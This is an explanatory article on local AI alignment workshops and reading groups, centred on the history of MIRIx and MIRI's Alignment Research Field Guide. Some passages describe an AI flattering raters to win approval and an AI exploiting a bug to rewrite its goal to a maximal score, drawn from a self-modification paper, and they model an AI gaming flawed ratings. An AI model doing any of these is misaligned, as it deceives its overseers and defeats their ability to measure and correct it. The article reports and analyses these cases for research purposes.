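# Local Research Workshops and Reading Groups as a Way to Build the AI Alignment Field

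## What a local alignment workshop is and what it is for

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers subjects such as security and government policy. A local alignment workshop is a meeting or series of meetings where people who live near one another work on alignment together. Most of them don't have jobs in the field. Since 2014, such workshops have been one of the ways alignment gets new researchers, along with reading groups, student groups and research weekends. This is usually called field-building, which means work meant to add people, ideas, institutions or money to a research field, as distinct from doing the research. *Building the field of AI safety*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, also counts fellowships, conferences and career guidance as field-building.

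Alignment is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behavior line by line. Training rewards some outputs over others, and the system may learn something the developers didn't intend. For example, if the reward is the approval of human raters, the system can earn it through flattery as well as accuracy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers today's training and control methods "likely insufficient" for future systems, and expects progress to need fields as far apart as cognitive science and information theory. Some of this work requires large computers, but some consists of finding a precise way to state the problem, which a few people may be able to do with a whiteboard.

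### Few jobs and few mentors

The alignment field was very small in 2014. One of its few employers was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of alignment. MIRI hired two research fellows that year, according to its *2014 review* (2015).

Estimates of the whole field's size are only rough guesses. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, with about 600 of the latter doing technical work. Its author looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn presence and output, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess. A reader who was around in 2015 commented that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. The author had estimated about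 50 for that year and agreed that this was too high. Either number of people would fit in one university department. Another reader noticed that the author had mostly revised the figures for past years upward, and suspected that the current count was too low by half or more.

A field that small can't train many people itself, because salaries are expensive and supervision takes up researchers' time. Reimbursing a stranger's expenses is much cheaper. In May 2014, MIRI (2014) offered to cover the expenses of mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers who organized their own workshops, through a program called MIRIx. A workshop could be a few friends reading papers and going out to dinner, or several days on one problem. MIRI said it wanted to get more people thinking about AI safety problems, find researchers to invite to its own workshops, and find people to hire. The last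 two goals are recruitment, which matters when judging whether the program worked.

The shortage has since shifted from beginners to senior researchers who can mentor them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the whole field's estimated headcount a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept under 3 percent of applicants, by the reviewer's count. Pivotal, which runs one of them, gives a range of 1 to 5 percent for programs of its kind. Because mentors are scarce, employers look for people who can work without much supervision. So one more enthusiastic newcomer is probably worth less to the field than in 2014, and a group that trains independent researchers is worth more.

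### Four choices, each local or central

A local group is a workshop, reading group or student group whose organizers live where it meets and choose its members and topics. In a centralized program, a single organization selects participants, supplies mentors and sets the schedule. Many real cases fall between the two, so it helps to ask who picks the members, who picks the topics, who pays and who judges the results. The table gives typical answers for five common forms, ordered roughly from most local to most central.

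| Form | Members | Topics | Money | Judging results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workshop | Organizers | Organizers | Organizers, or a center that refunds expenses | Organizers |
| Reading group | Organizers | Organizers, or a center's curriculum | Little to pay for | Often nobody |
| Student group | Student organizers | Student organizers | Often a center | Organizers and their funder |
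| Hub of a distributed event | Local organizer | Mostly the center | Mostly the center | The center |
| Centralized fellowship | The center and its mentors | Mentors | The center | The center and its mentors |

Few groups or workshops sit wholly at one end of this range. MIRIx groups chose their own people and problems, but MIRI reimbursed their expenses, sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting, and wrote a manual for them. One MIRIx workshop took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research institute at Oxford. FHI named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the attendees, both central figures in the field.

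Reading groups vary just as much. Some are a few people discussing a paper. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign-ups open* (2025), a call for organizers from the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), describes the other extreme, a course that relies heavily on central support. The local group advertises the course, recruits the participants and talks to the keen ones afterwards. The network supplies application forms, marketing templates and training for discussion leaders, and nearly all the readings come from one of two ready-made curricula.

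Student groups usually choose their own activities, though their money may come from elsewhere. Pathfinder, a fellowship for their organizers, covers "everything from compute to speaker events to pizza" and pairs each organizer with a more experienced one. It is selective, so a central organization has some say in which groups get help. A hub is less independent than a student group. It is a local site where people take part together in an event that also runs online and elsewhere. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* describes one such weekend, for which the local organizer found the house, speakers and food, while Apart Research, which ran the wider event, provided the prizes, judging and online platform.

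Even a centralized program may not run everything centrally. MATS, a research fellowship, is a clear example of a centralized program. It provides ten weeks of mentorship with a stipend, a computing budget, housing and meals (MATS, 2026). But it first reviewed applications centrally for its summer 2026 cohort. Before that, each mentor's "stream" reviewed its own (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026).

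"Decentralized" is therefore a matter of degree, and a group can be decentralized in one respect but not another. The four choices also differ in importance. A group can take a center's money for snacks and still work on whatever it likes, at least until the funding is up for renewal, but following someone else's syllabus makes it much harder to come up with unusual questions.

### What a group can produce

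A local group may produce researchers, papers or ideas. Papers are the easiest to count, but few groups write many. Ideas are easy to produce but hard to trace. The FHI workshop's reported output was strategic considerations, research ideas and comments on an existing agenda, any of which might have shaped later work or soon been forgotten. Most funders care mainly about researchers, who take longer to train than a workshop lasts.

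The path from first contact to paid research usually has several steps. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges the field's programs in a "Readiness Grid". At the bottom are things anyone can start this week without permission, including reading groups, local university groups and hackathons (events where teams build or research something in a weekend). Next come structured introductory courses, then first research projects under a mentor, then competitive and usually full-time fellowships such as MATS, with jobs beyond them. The author filled in the grid with help from an AI model and admits that the placements are "somewhat vibes based". One commenter thought it "wild" to put two part-time programs in the same box as a full-time fellowship, but that dispute concerns the middle of the grid, above local groups.

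Adam Kaufman's career shows how the steps can connect. As a student, he joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group and met the head of Redwood Research, an alignment organization, at one of the group's retreats. He then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on as an employee. His story appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who makes grants to such programs at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Bergal acknowledges that the stories are to some extent cherry-picked. They show that the path exists, but not how many people started on it and stopped.

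### Twenty researchers or eight

Nor does it follow that a group made every researcher who passed through it. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose 100 people attend a workshop, and 20 of them later publish alignment research. For simplicity, let publishing count as becoming a researcher. Now suppose that 12 of the 20 would have published anyway, because they were already reading the papers and would have found some other way in. The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Here it is

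20 − 12 = 8 researchers.

The conversion rate is the share of participants who become alignment researchers and would not have done so otherwise, so it is 8 out of 100, or 8 percent. An organizer who reports 20 percent has claimed credit for the other 12. (The phrase has another use, which invites confusion. The MATS analysis uses "conversion rate" for the share of applicants who get from one stage of admissions to the next, as when 2,203 applications led to 126 offers.)

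Comparing attendees with people who stayed away doesn't solve the problem by itself. Say that among 100 computer science students who never came, 2 went on to publish. The gap between the two groups is 18, and it has two parts:

20 − 2 = (20 − 12) + (12 − 2) = 8 + 10.

The workshop still caused the 8, but the 10 is a selection effect, a difference in results that comes from who was admitted or chose to join. People who give up a Saturday to talk about alignment were already more likely than the average student to end up working on it.

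In practice, nobody observes the 12. Organizers can only estimate it, by asking alumni what they would have done otherwise or by finding a comparison group that resembles the attendees more closely. Kairos (2026), the organization that runs Pathfinder, found around 80 people who had gone into full-time AI safety jobs after its programs. Its staff believe that a large fraction of those careers are mostly due to Kairos, partly because many of the people had dealt with no other program, but they acknowledge that this is harder to establish than the count. The 80 corresponds to the 20 in the example, and the figure corresponding to the 8 is unknown.

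Stricter admission can make this worse. If an organizer admits only people with a draft paper, the 20 will rise, but so will the 12, and the effect may shrink. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes the converse point that a fellowship that accepts people without a strong commitment to the cause may lose more of them afterwards, but has more room to change what they do.

The arithmetic also treats the outcome as yes or no, but some of the effect is on timing. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker whom Bergal interviewed, guessed that she took AI safety seriously perhaps six months earlier because of friends at Oxford who were already thinking about it. If she would have come to it anyway, their influence counts for nothing in the subtraction above. But she also said that the earlier start led to a summer fellowship, and six months may matter a lot in a field whose members think they are short of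 time.

### The case for local groups, and the case against

Both cases rest on claims that still need testing. Supporters first argue that local groups can operate in more places than any fellowship in Berkeley or London will staff. In *Bryce Robertson's Shortform*, Robertson announced a map of in-person AI safety communities and counted over 100 worldwide. The directory behind the map, *Communities* (updated in March 2026), includes a monthly study group in Tokyo, a physical space for mathematics and AI safety in Moscow, and a fortnightly meeting in Frankfurt.

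Bergal sets out what field-builders call the multiplier argument: someone who spends a little time bringing an equally talented friend into the field for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. This holds only if the friend is as able as they are and easy to persuade. It also assumes the friend would not have joined anyway, which is the problem of the 12 again.

The most distinctive argument for local groups is about ideas. MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide*, the manual for MIRIx groups, asks the reader to imagine moving a solid iron cube one meter on a side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds, so around 150 people should be strong enough to move it, but only ten or so can get their hands on it. Local groups add surface area, so that more people can work on the problem. MIRI did not want to be the bottleneck or the authority on what kinds of thinking were allowed. It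 wanted "a field full of explorers, not exploiters". The analogy is weaker on direction, because everyone around a cube can see which way it has to go, whereas a group of newcomers to alignment may work hard on an approach without knowing that somebody tried and abandoned it years ago.

The main argument against local workshops is that experts are scarce, and bringing beginners together in a hundred cities does not put experts in those cities. Selection is also weak, since a small group mostly works with whoever turns up, whereas MATS can choose among thousands. How much this matters depends on how well central selection works. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, even the best methods of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, and reviewers facing thousands of applications have little time for each. An open workshop in Frankfurt may reach some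 of the people they miss.

Critics also object that local groups duplicate effort, since a hundred groups can end up writing a hundred syllabi and making the same beginner's mistakes. Sharing materials would reduce this duplication, and ENAIS offers templates and shared curricula. But groups that all read the same eight weeks of material are likely to come away with similar questions, which weakens the argument that local groups add variety. Some duplication is worth accepting if local groups sometimes think of things the center would have missed, but if they rarely do, they should share a syllabus and save the time.

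## Setting up a network of local workshops: MIRIx, 2014 to 2024

MIRIx, the first network of local alignment workshops, grew out of a meetup that MIRI had not planned. In early 2014, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were both working on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They knew each other from the Los Angeles meetup for readers of Less Wrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. On April 20, in *Southern California FAI Workshop*, Garrabrant (2014) invited anyone interested to spend the next Saturday working on such problems at an institute of the University of Southern California. ("FAI" stood for "Friendly AI", MIRI's usual term at the time for advanced AI that would be good for humanity.) Garrabrant linked five papers and suggested looking at one or two. Newcomers would probably need some mathematics but no experience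 with AI, and underqualified people were welcome too.

According to *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*, nine people attended, stayed on topic for seven hours, produced no major results, and decided to meet monthly. Its author spent most of the next day writing up the group's main idea before finding that it didn't work. One participant, who admitted knowing little mathematics, wrote that "the other participants were madmen" and planned to come back.

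MIRI paid for the food, but the organizers' only other connection to it was that some of them had attended its workshops. Garrabrant recalled in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that he had not contacted MIRI by then, so presumably somebody else arranged the dinner, most likely Demski, who had been to a MIRI workshop.

### What to call it

The organizers first called the event the "Mini-MIRI Workshop". Alex Mennen, who later became the Los Angeles group's contact, commented that it wasn't affiliated with MIRI, and Garrabrant changed the title. One of the founders later recalled that MIRI had also asked them to drop the name, because it implied that MIRI was running the meetings. MIRI suggested "MIRIx" instead, by analogy with TEDx, the name TED licenses for events that other people organize.

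The new name suited both MIRI and the workshop organizers. MIRI couldn't check what a few volunteers did on a Saturday, and without the new name, outsiders might have blamed it for the results. The organizers got a name that Less Wrong readers recognized.

The rules about what to work on were vaguer. Garrabrant had promised that the workshop would try to follow MIRI's guidelines for doing research that reduces existential risk rather than increasing it. In practice this meant abstract mathematics, with no discussion of how to make an AI system run fast enough to be useful. When a reader asked whether anyone had written these guidelines down, Demski said he didn't believe so. As a first approximation, he suggested publishing ideas that help specifically with Friendly AI and keeping back ideas that would help AI in general. The reader replied that anyone with a cool idea has a strong motive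 to decide that it is safe. This objection is fair, especially for a group of beginners, who may not be able to tell which ideas are dangerous.

### Expenses paid, content free

MIRI announced the funding program on May 29, 2014, about a month after the first Los Angeles meeting. Organizers applied to have expenses reimbursed, and sometimes also got a tutorial from a MIRI researcher, in person or by Skype. MIRI let each group decide what to do, saying "It's up to you". The published terms did not set a syllabus or minimum attendance, or require groups to report results.

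This made the program cheap to run and easy to join. It also meant that MIRI learned what a group had done only if someone chose to write in, which is one reason the history of MIRIx is patchy.

MIRI found its first organizers among Less Wrong readers, who already held meetups. The Los Angeles group held its second meeting on June 14, now under the new name, and *Second MIRIxLosAngeles Meeting* ended by suggesting that readers elsewhere host their own. The following month, a group in Atlanta advertised its first meeting as a Less Wrong meetup. The organizer in Waterloo, Ontario, wrote to the local Less Wrong mailing list. Using an existing community saved a lot of work, but it makes the effect of MIRIx harder to judge, because many attendees had probably already read about MIRI's ideas, and some would have become involved with MIRI without a local workshop.

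### Whom the program served

MIRI had three aims for the program: to find workshop guests, to find employees, and to get more people to think about AI safety problems. The first two served MIRI directly, and only the third mainly served the field.

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) listed MIRIx under recruiting, along with tutorials in various cities, possible cash prizes and advertisements in mathematics journals. MIRI expected most of these activities to help create a field as well, but it would put recruiting first where there was a steep tradeoff. MIRI had also found that newcomers struggled to contribute at its own research workshops because they needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. It therefore planned to fill those workshops mostly or entirely with "veterans". Local groups were a cheap way for everyone else to spend more time on the problems, although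 MIRI didn't make this argument explicitly.

The argument for putting recruitment first was that alignment research is best done full-time and that only MIRI offered such jobs. If that was right, recruiting for MIRI was nearly the same as recruiting for the field in 2014. That changed once other organizations began to hire. If a MIRIx participant took an alignment job elsewhere, the field gained a researcher, but MIRI's money had brought it neither a workshop guest nor an employee.

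### The first year

By March 2015, MIRI counted 14 active groups around the world and around 85 people who had attended at least one MIRIx workshop, or about six people per group. Still, MIRI had only four full-time technical researchers at the time, so 85 people were a large number for it to reach through workshops hosted by others.

MIRI was also creating ways for people in local groups to move toward a job. It was inviting people who showed promise in MIRIx groups to its summer workshops, and it had begun to pay "particularly productive" participants to do part-time remote research on its problems. It didn't publish how many people it invited or paid. About 25 people had confirmed that they were interested in and available for an introductory workshop that summer, but MIRI didn't distinguish those who came through MIRIx from those who had applied on their own.

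Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research program had grown less than hoped in 2014, mostly because MIRI lacked the staff to launch new recruitment initiatives. MIRI therefore contracted James Cook, a MIRIx participant, to manage the program and help it grow. Muehlhauser reported total contributions of about $1.24 million for the year but no separate cost for MIRIx, so outsiders cannot estimate what MIRI spent per participant.

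Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, left two months later. No later count of MIRIx participants seems to exist, though this may have nothing to do with the change of director. As a result, almost all the numbers about the ten-year program come from its first ten months.

### Atlanta, Waterloo and Oxford

The events called "workshops" varied widely. *MIRIxAtlanta* (2014) advertised a Saturday evening event in July for people interested in "math, programming, or AI", with two recommended readings on decision theory and snacks provided.

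The Waterloo workshop was more of a seminar. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes a February meeting of four people who had three papers to discuss, including one by Demski. They spent most of the time reading through a paper by Paul Christiano about reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, stopping at whatever seemed interesting or confusing. Sam Eisenstat concluded that logic was the most important thing for the members to learn, passed on someone else's textbook recommendation and offered to lecture. Eisenstat also copied the report to Cook, MIRI's new contractor, who therefore heard from at least one group.

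In July 2014, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a MIRIx workshop in Oxford. FHI named eight attendees from six organizations, including Bostrom, Christiano, the philosopher Toby Ord, Katja Grace of MIRI, and Mark Gubrud of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They met to develop the technical agenda for AI safety, which meant helping to decide which problems people should work on. The attendees already knew the subject, and MIRI hardly needed a funding program to find them. Here "MIRIx" was simply a label for a meeting of experts that MIRI had helped to arrange. MIRI's final list includes an Oxford group with a different contact, but no record connects that group to this workshop.

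This range makes the totals hard to interpret, because someone who attended an event in Decatur, Georgia, for the snacks counts the same as someone who spent a day setting a research agenda.

### A theorem from Canberra

The clearest research result from a group outside Los Angeles is a paper by four researchers at the Australian National University in Canberra, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). They asked whether an AI system that can rewrite its own goals would choose to do so. In one of their examples, an AI plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens on the board.

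In their model, the agent makes two choices at each step: an action in the world, and the utility function (the rule for scoring outcomes) that it will use from the next step on. It tries to maximize a discounted sum of scores,

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …,

where each score is between 0 and 1, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that playing chess properly scores 0.6 per step on average. The total is then 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. With the replacement goal, the score is 1 at every step, for a total of 10. But an agent with that goal has no reason to play well, so suppose that by the original goal its future is worth 0. What the agent does depends on how it evaluates the future:

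- If it scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, it compares 10 with 6 and makes the switch.
- If it scores the future by its current goal but doesn't foresee that a new goal will change its behavior, it expects 6 either way. It has no reason to switch, but no reason to refrain.
- If it scores the future by its current goal and does foresee the change, it compares 6 with 0 and keeps playing chess.

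Tom Everitt and three colleagues proved that self-modification is harmless only for an agent that evaluates the future in the last of these ways. Bill Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that doesn't modify itself. The Canberra result was that all its optimal policies are essentially non-modifying, which is more reassuring because a designer wants to rule out failure, not just show that success is possible. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that tampers with the evidence it receives, for example by hacking the chess program to report a win. Everitt and Marcus Hutter, one of the three colleagues, addressed that problem in a companion paper.

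MIRI (2016) reported in its newsletter that Hutter's research group had based the paper on results from a MIRIx workshop. MIRI did not name the workshop, but it was very likely the one in Canberra, because all the authors worked there and Everitt was the city's MIRIx contact. David Johnston and Samuel Rathmanner also took part in the workshop but were not authors.

It is unclear how much credit MIRIx should get for the paper. Hutter already led an academic group that worked on the theory of general AI, and the group presented several other alignment papers at the same conference that year. Everitt, then a doctoral student, gave a talk on the companion paper in a colloquium series that MIRI and FHI ran. Researchers like these might well have written about self-modification anyway. The workshop may have helped the work or made it happen sooner, but it didn't turn outsiders into researchers.

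MIRIxLosAngeles also had a paper at that conference. MIRI (2016) reported that Evan Lloyd represented the group and presented work on the probabilities of unproved mathematical statements, the subject that had brought Garrabrant and Demski together.

### Where the organizers went

Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI in August 2014 to talk about their research, and both later joined. In March 2015 Garrabrant asked about a summer job, became a contractor instead, and went full-time that December. Demski accepted a research fellowship in 2016, pending completion of a PhD, according to MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016). This is the sort of path MIRI had hoped for, but the two had started their group before the program existed, so the program can't have caused them to start it, though it may have helped them continue.

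Organizers in other cities also went on to do alignment research:

- Eisenstat, from the Waterloo group, appears with a MIRI affiliation among the attendees of a November 2017 event in MIRI's *Research Workshops*.
- Vanessa Kosoy, one of two contacts for Tel Aviv, was a MIRI research associate by 2019 and wrote on how a learning system can avoid traps with a little help.
- Vladimir Mikulik, the Oxford contact, was an equal co-author with Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, about trained AI systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. Garrabrant was another co-author. The title page thanks 14 people by name, but no MIRIx group.
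- Tomáš Gavenčiak, the Prague contact, joined a team on value learning in games at the second AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams work on research projects.

This list is weak evidence of what MIRIx achieved. None of these sources credits a MIRIx group with the person's career, and the list of contacts has no dates. Kosoy, for example, may have been working with MIRI before becoming a contact. There is also a selection effect, since people who volunteer to organize an alignment workshop are the ones most likely to do alignment research anyway. A list of ordinary participants would be more informative, but MIRI never published one.

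### Revival and closure

In 2019 MIRI tried to revive the network. It released the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, its manual for local groups, and announced that several groups had been "ramping up their activity". The details were more modest, with Daniel Hermann starting a group in Irvine, California, a small group in Seattle restarting, and the organizers in Vancouver looking for more people.

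In 2014 MIRI's example of a simple workshop was some friends reading its papers together, but in 2019 it hoped that groups would "help actually solve the problem, not just follow directions". It specifically mentioned embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant, who had themselves begun in a local group, had published a series on this the year before, so groups elsewhere could work on the questions in that series.

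Other changes at MIRI probably made local groups less useful to it. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization, began a series of AI risk workshops for computer scientists in February 2018. They ran eight that year and many more in 2019, which gave MIRI another way to meet possible recruits. In November 2018 MIRI also announced that it would keep most of its research private by default, which meant local groups couldn't build on the results it withheld.

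At some point in or after May 2021, MIRI's home page still had a link for people who wanted to run a MIRIx event. On the program's page, MIRI now states that it discontinued MIRIx "as of 2024" and thanks past organizers and participants. It gives no reason there and doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere.

MIRI's change of direction is the most obvious explanation. MIRI (2024) reported that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It then moved toward communications and governance in 2023, having concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", both at MIRI and in the wider field. After reaching that conclusion, MIRI would have had much less use for a program that found alignment researchers for it to hire. But this explanation is inferred from the timing, and the groups may equally have stopped asking for money years earlier.

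The final list has 15 groups in ten countries, from Columbus, Ohio, to Kagoshima, Japan. The total was close to the 14 of 2015, but the groups on the list had changed. Atlanta and Waterloo had gone, and so had Irvine, which may never have started. Even without Irvine, at least 17 groups existed at some point. It is unclear how many of the final 15 were still meeting, since a name and a contact can stay on a web page long after a group's last meeting.

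### Measured against its aims

MIRIx got about 85 people thinking about AI safety problems in its first ten months, and an unknown number in the nine years after that. Many of them came from Less Wrong, where these problems were already a regular topic, so it matters more how many thought about the problems harder or for longer because of the workshops, but nobody seems to have asked them.

There is less evidence about invitations to MIRI's own workshops. MIRI was inviting promising participants in 2015, but it never reported how many accepted or how they did.

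More MIRIx participants went on to work for MIRI than one might expect from a program that mostly paid for food. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat all came to work there, Cook became a contractor, and some participants did paid remote research. MIRI published no total for MIRIx, but its *2016 Summer Program Recap* (2016) counted one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 session of Summer Fellows, a program MIRI ran centrally. Garrabrant attended that session in July 2015 and joined MIRI full-time five months later, so he may well be the full-time researcher in that count. If so, adding up the two programs' hires would count him twice.

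If MIRIx cost as little as its terms suggest, it needed to account for only a small part of one of these careers to be worth the money, and it probably did that in its first two years. The period after 2016 is hard to judge because MIRI kept no public record of how often the groups met, what they spent, or what their members would have done without them.

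## Running a research meeting

MIRI published its *Alignment Research Field Guide* in early 2019, after paying for local workshops for almost five years. The guide is probably the fullest written method for running such groups. MIRI wrote it with MIRIx in mind, but other organizers found it too, and a group in Berlin linked to it when announcing its first meetup in 2022.

The advice comes from MIRI researchers' experience working with each other. They call their models of group dynamics "half-baked" and tell readers to work out their own. Nobody seems to have checked whether groups that follow the guide do better than groups that don't.

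### Two people first, then six

MIRI recommends finding one or two partners, but no more, and doing research together a few times before advertising anything. Two people can agree on a direction and a time more easily than eight can. Founders who skip this step will probably end up with long email threads about dates and a first meeting spent discussing what the group is for.

The founders then hold a meeting with three to six new people, not twenty or thirty, because they need to show the newcomers a way of working that already suits the founders, and this is hard to do in a crowd. After that, it is better to add people one or two at a time. When a group grows too fast, newcomers tend not to know what they are supposed to do and wait for somebody to lecture them.

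This first larger meeting should formally elect a president. The president may not do much, but somebody needs the authority to set an agenda and choose between several good options. Otherwise, a group can spend half an hour discussing topics without picking one.

Meetings can be weekly, fortnightly or monthly, and last from an hour to a day. MIRI advises choosing a schedule that suits the founders and confirming the next date before anyone leaves. Moving the meeting each time to suit everyone puts people off. Members can miss a meeting now and then, as long as 70 to 90 percent of the group stays the same.

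MIRI also thinks organizers spend too little on food. It suggests estimating what a 15 percent improvement in the group's thinking and mood would be worth. For six people meeting for four hours, with their time valued at $20 an hour each, that is 0.15 × 24 × $20 = $72, much more than a few bags of chips cost. Hungry people do stop concentrating, though the 15 percent figure is only illustrative.

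MIRI's advice on membership is surprisingly strict for a program meant to widen participation. It wants a clear difference between being welcome at a meeting and being a full member, with a few people empowered to refuse membership without giving reasons. Turning someone away is less awkward than losing the whole group because nobody dared to do it. A group is in trouble when good members quietly stop coming while a difficult one stays. However, organizers who rely on instinct about who fits in may choose people like themselves. That would weaken one of the better arguments for local groups, that they can find people whom central selection misses.

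Members also need something to do. A newcomer might give a ten-minute talk at their third meeting and set the agenda at about their fifth. MIRI reasons that people don't feel loyal to a group that asks nothing of them. If the founders are still doing everything after a year, they have probably asked too little of the other members.

### Who talks and who listens

A meeting starts with everyone writing questions, confusions or half-developed ideas where the whole group can see them. Anyone who can't think of a question should try to explain how to solve the whole problem until they get stuck. People then offer to lead discussions of whatever excites them, and the meeting splits into small groups, which talk for 45 minutes and then come back together to report briefly. After a short break, everyone adds new questions to the list and the cycle repeats.

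The group splits up because MIRI's researchers found their conversations went better when mostly two people were talking. They call the person trying to convey an idea the transmitter and the person trying to understand it the receiver. The receiver restates the idea in different words, writes it on the whiteboard as precisely as possible, looks for at least two interpretations, and then asks a question that would tell them apart. Anyone else listens for places where the two misunderstand each other or agree too quickly, and speaks less than 10 percent of the words.

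The receiver should wait until an idea is clear before criticizing it. A transmitter may have a useful intuition but a bad first argument for it, and attacking the argument can lose the intuition too. Once there is a definite proposal, the receiver should try hard to find flaws in it. The method is failing if the receiver just nods along, if the transmitter starts performing for the audience, or if people explain everything at a level that all five listeners can follow.

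MIRI wants fewer than half of a group's meetings, and ideally fewer than a third, to focus on existing material. There is always more to read, and nobody can tell in advance how much is enough, so a beginner can put off original thinking indefinitely. A group with this problem can summarize many papers without being able to say what confuses its members. By MIRI's standard, a meeting like the 2015 Waterloo workshop, which spent most of its time on one paper, would be fine occasionally but not as a habit.

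### A four-hour meeting

The following meeting is invented but uses MIRI's structure. Six people meet at one o'clock and split into two groups of three. The table covers the group made up of Ana, Ben and Chloe.

| Time | Activity | What Ana's group has by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00–1:20 | Everyone lists questions and picks one | "Why do AI systems flatter people?" |
| 1:20–2:05 | Small groups talk | A simple model of an AI choosing among answers |
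| 2:05–2:25 | Groups report, take a break and add questions | "If the ratings are nearly right, is the choice nearly the best?" |
| 2:25–3:10 | Small groups talk | A precise claim and a counterexample |
| 3:10–3:50 | Groups report and eat | A guess at the correct claim |
| 3:50–4:35 | Small groups talk | A proof and a harder question |
| 4:35–5:00 | Groups report, assign the write-up and fix the next date | A topic for next time |

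Ana begins as the transmitter. She thinks that a system trained on human approval gives worse answers as it gets better at winning approval. Ben, the receiver, thinks she could mean either that the raters are getting worse at judging or that they make the same mistakes while the system gets better at finding them. Ana means the second. Chloe notices that Ana uses "worse" to mean worse than the system's earlier answers, while Ben means worse than the best answer available. They settle on Ben's definition because it lets them ignore how the system changes over time.

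They then throw out everything else they can, which leaves an AI with a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer has a true value V and a rating R, and the AI picks the one with the highest rating. Theorists often work this way because they can't test an idea against data and need simple examples instead. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, whose account of how people solve major problems starts with isolating a "toy model".

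In the second session, the group decides that "nearly right" means no rating is off by more than some amount ε. Ana claims that the AI's choice is then at most ε worse than the best answer. Her claim is precise enough for Ben to test, so he sets ε to 1 and tries some numbers. Suppose the best answer is worth 10 but the raters give it 9, and another answer is worth 8.2 but they give it 9.1. Both ratings are within 1 of the true value. The AI picks the second answer, which is 1.8 worse than the best, so Ana's claim is false.

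Over food, Chloe realizes that there are two errors to add up, because the raters can underrate the best answer and overrate the chosen one. She takes over as transmitter and proposes a limit of 2ε. Writing b for the best answer and c for the chosen one, the group finds a proof:

V(c) ≥ R(c) − ε ≥ R(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because no rating is off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because the AI preferred c to b.

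Ben then asks what happens if the ratings are only accurate on average. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and the raters get 999 exactly right, including the best, which is worth 10. The last answer is worthless, but they rate it 11. The average error is only 0.011, yet the AI picks the worthless answer and gets 0 instead of 10. So the guarantee depends on the largest error rather than the average one, and the group decides to discuss next time how raters could find their worst mistakes.

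Real meetings are rarely this tidy. The main idea of the first Los Angeles workshop, for example, didn't survive being written up.

A more awkward problem with the example is that the 2ε bound isn't new. It is a standard step in machine learning theory, where it helps explain why a model that does well on enough training data also does well on new data. Anyone who had taken a course that covered it would have recognized it in a minute. Whether the group wasted its afternoon depends on what the meeting was for.

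### Reading first or thinking first

In 2019, MIRI told beginners to start with their own questions and go to the literature when those questions required it. In 2014, though, newcomers to its workshops had struggled without better tutorials and more time. MIRI considered holding one- or two-day events for tutorials and questions, with no new research. It had also noticed that the people who had contributed most had read Eliezer Yudkowsky's long series of essays on Less Wrong. That is weak evidence for reading first, since people who enjoyed those essays were also more likely to turn up at MIRI.

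In November 2014, MIRI (2014) announced *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, by Nate Soares, which covered the textbooks and papers people needed to follow its current research. MIRI intended to update the guide regularly, but it changed little after 2015, as MIRI admitted in a note in 2019 and again in June 2022.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The 2014 finding concerned contributions at the cutting edge, made alongside people who had followed the research for a long time. The 2019 advice was to stop judging an afternoon by external standards and ask whether the members understood more than before. By that measure, Ana's group did well. Local groups could also give newcomers some of the time that those in 2014 lacked. But MIRI also hoped that local groups would help solve alignment, and external standards matter for that goal. The guide contains no evidence that the understanding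 people gain this way later leads to new results.

A comment under MIRI's guide describes how an organizer in Paris rescued a January 2019 meetup about a paper on reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems through rewards. The attendees included a doctoral candidate in economics, a computer science PhD and a teenager who had competed in international programming olympiads. None of them could explain the basic setup of reinforcement learning, so they had little to ask about the paper. The organizer dropped the plan and asked what each of them would do if they were the only alignment researcher left on Earth and could not recruit others. The teenager took the marker and began working out the probability that the alignment problem would be solved without him.

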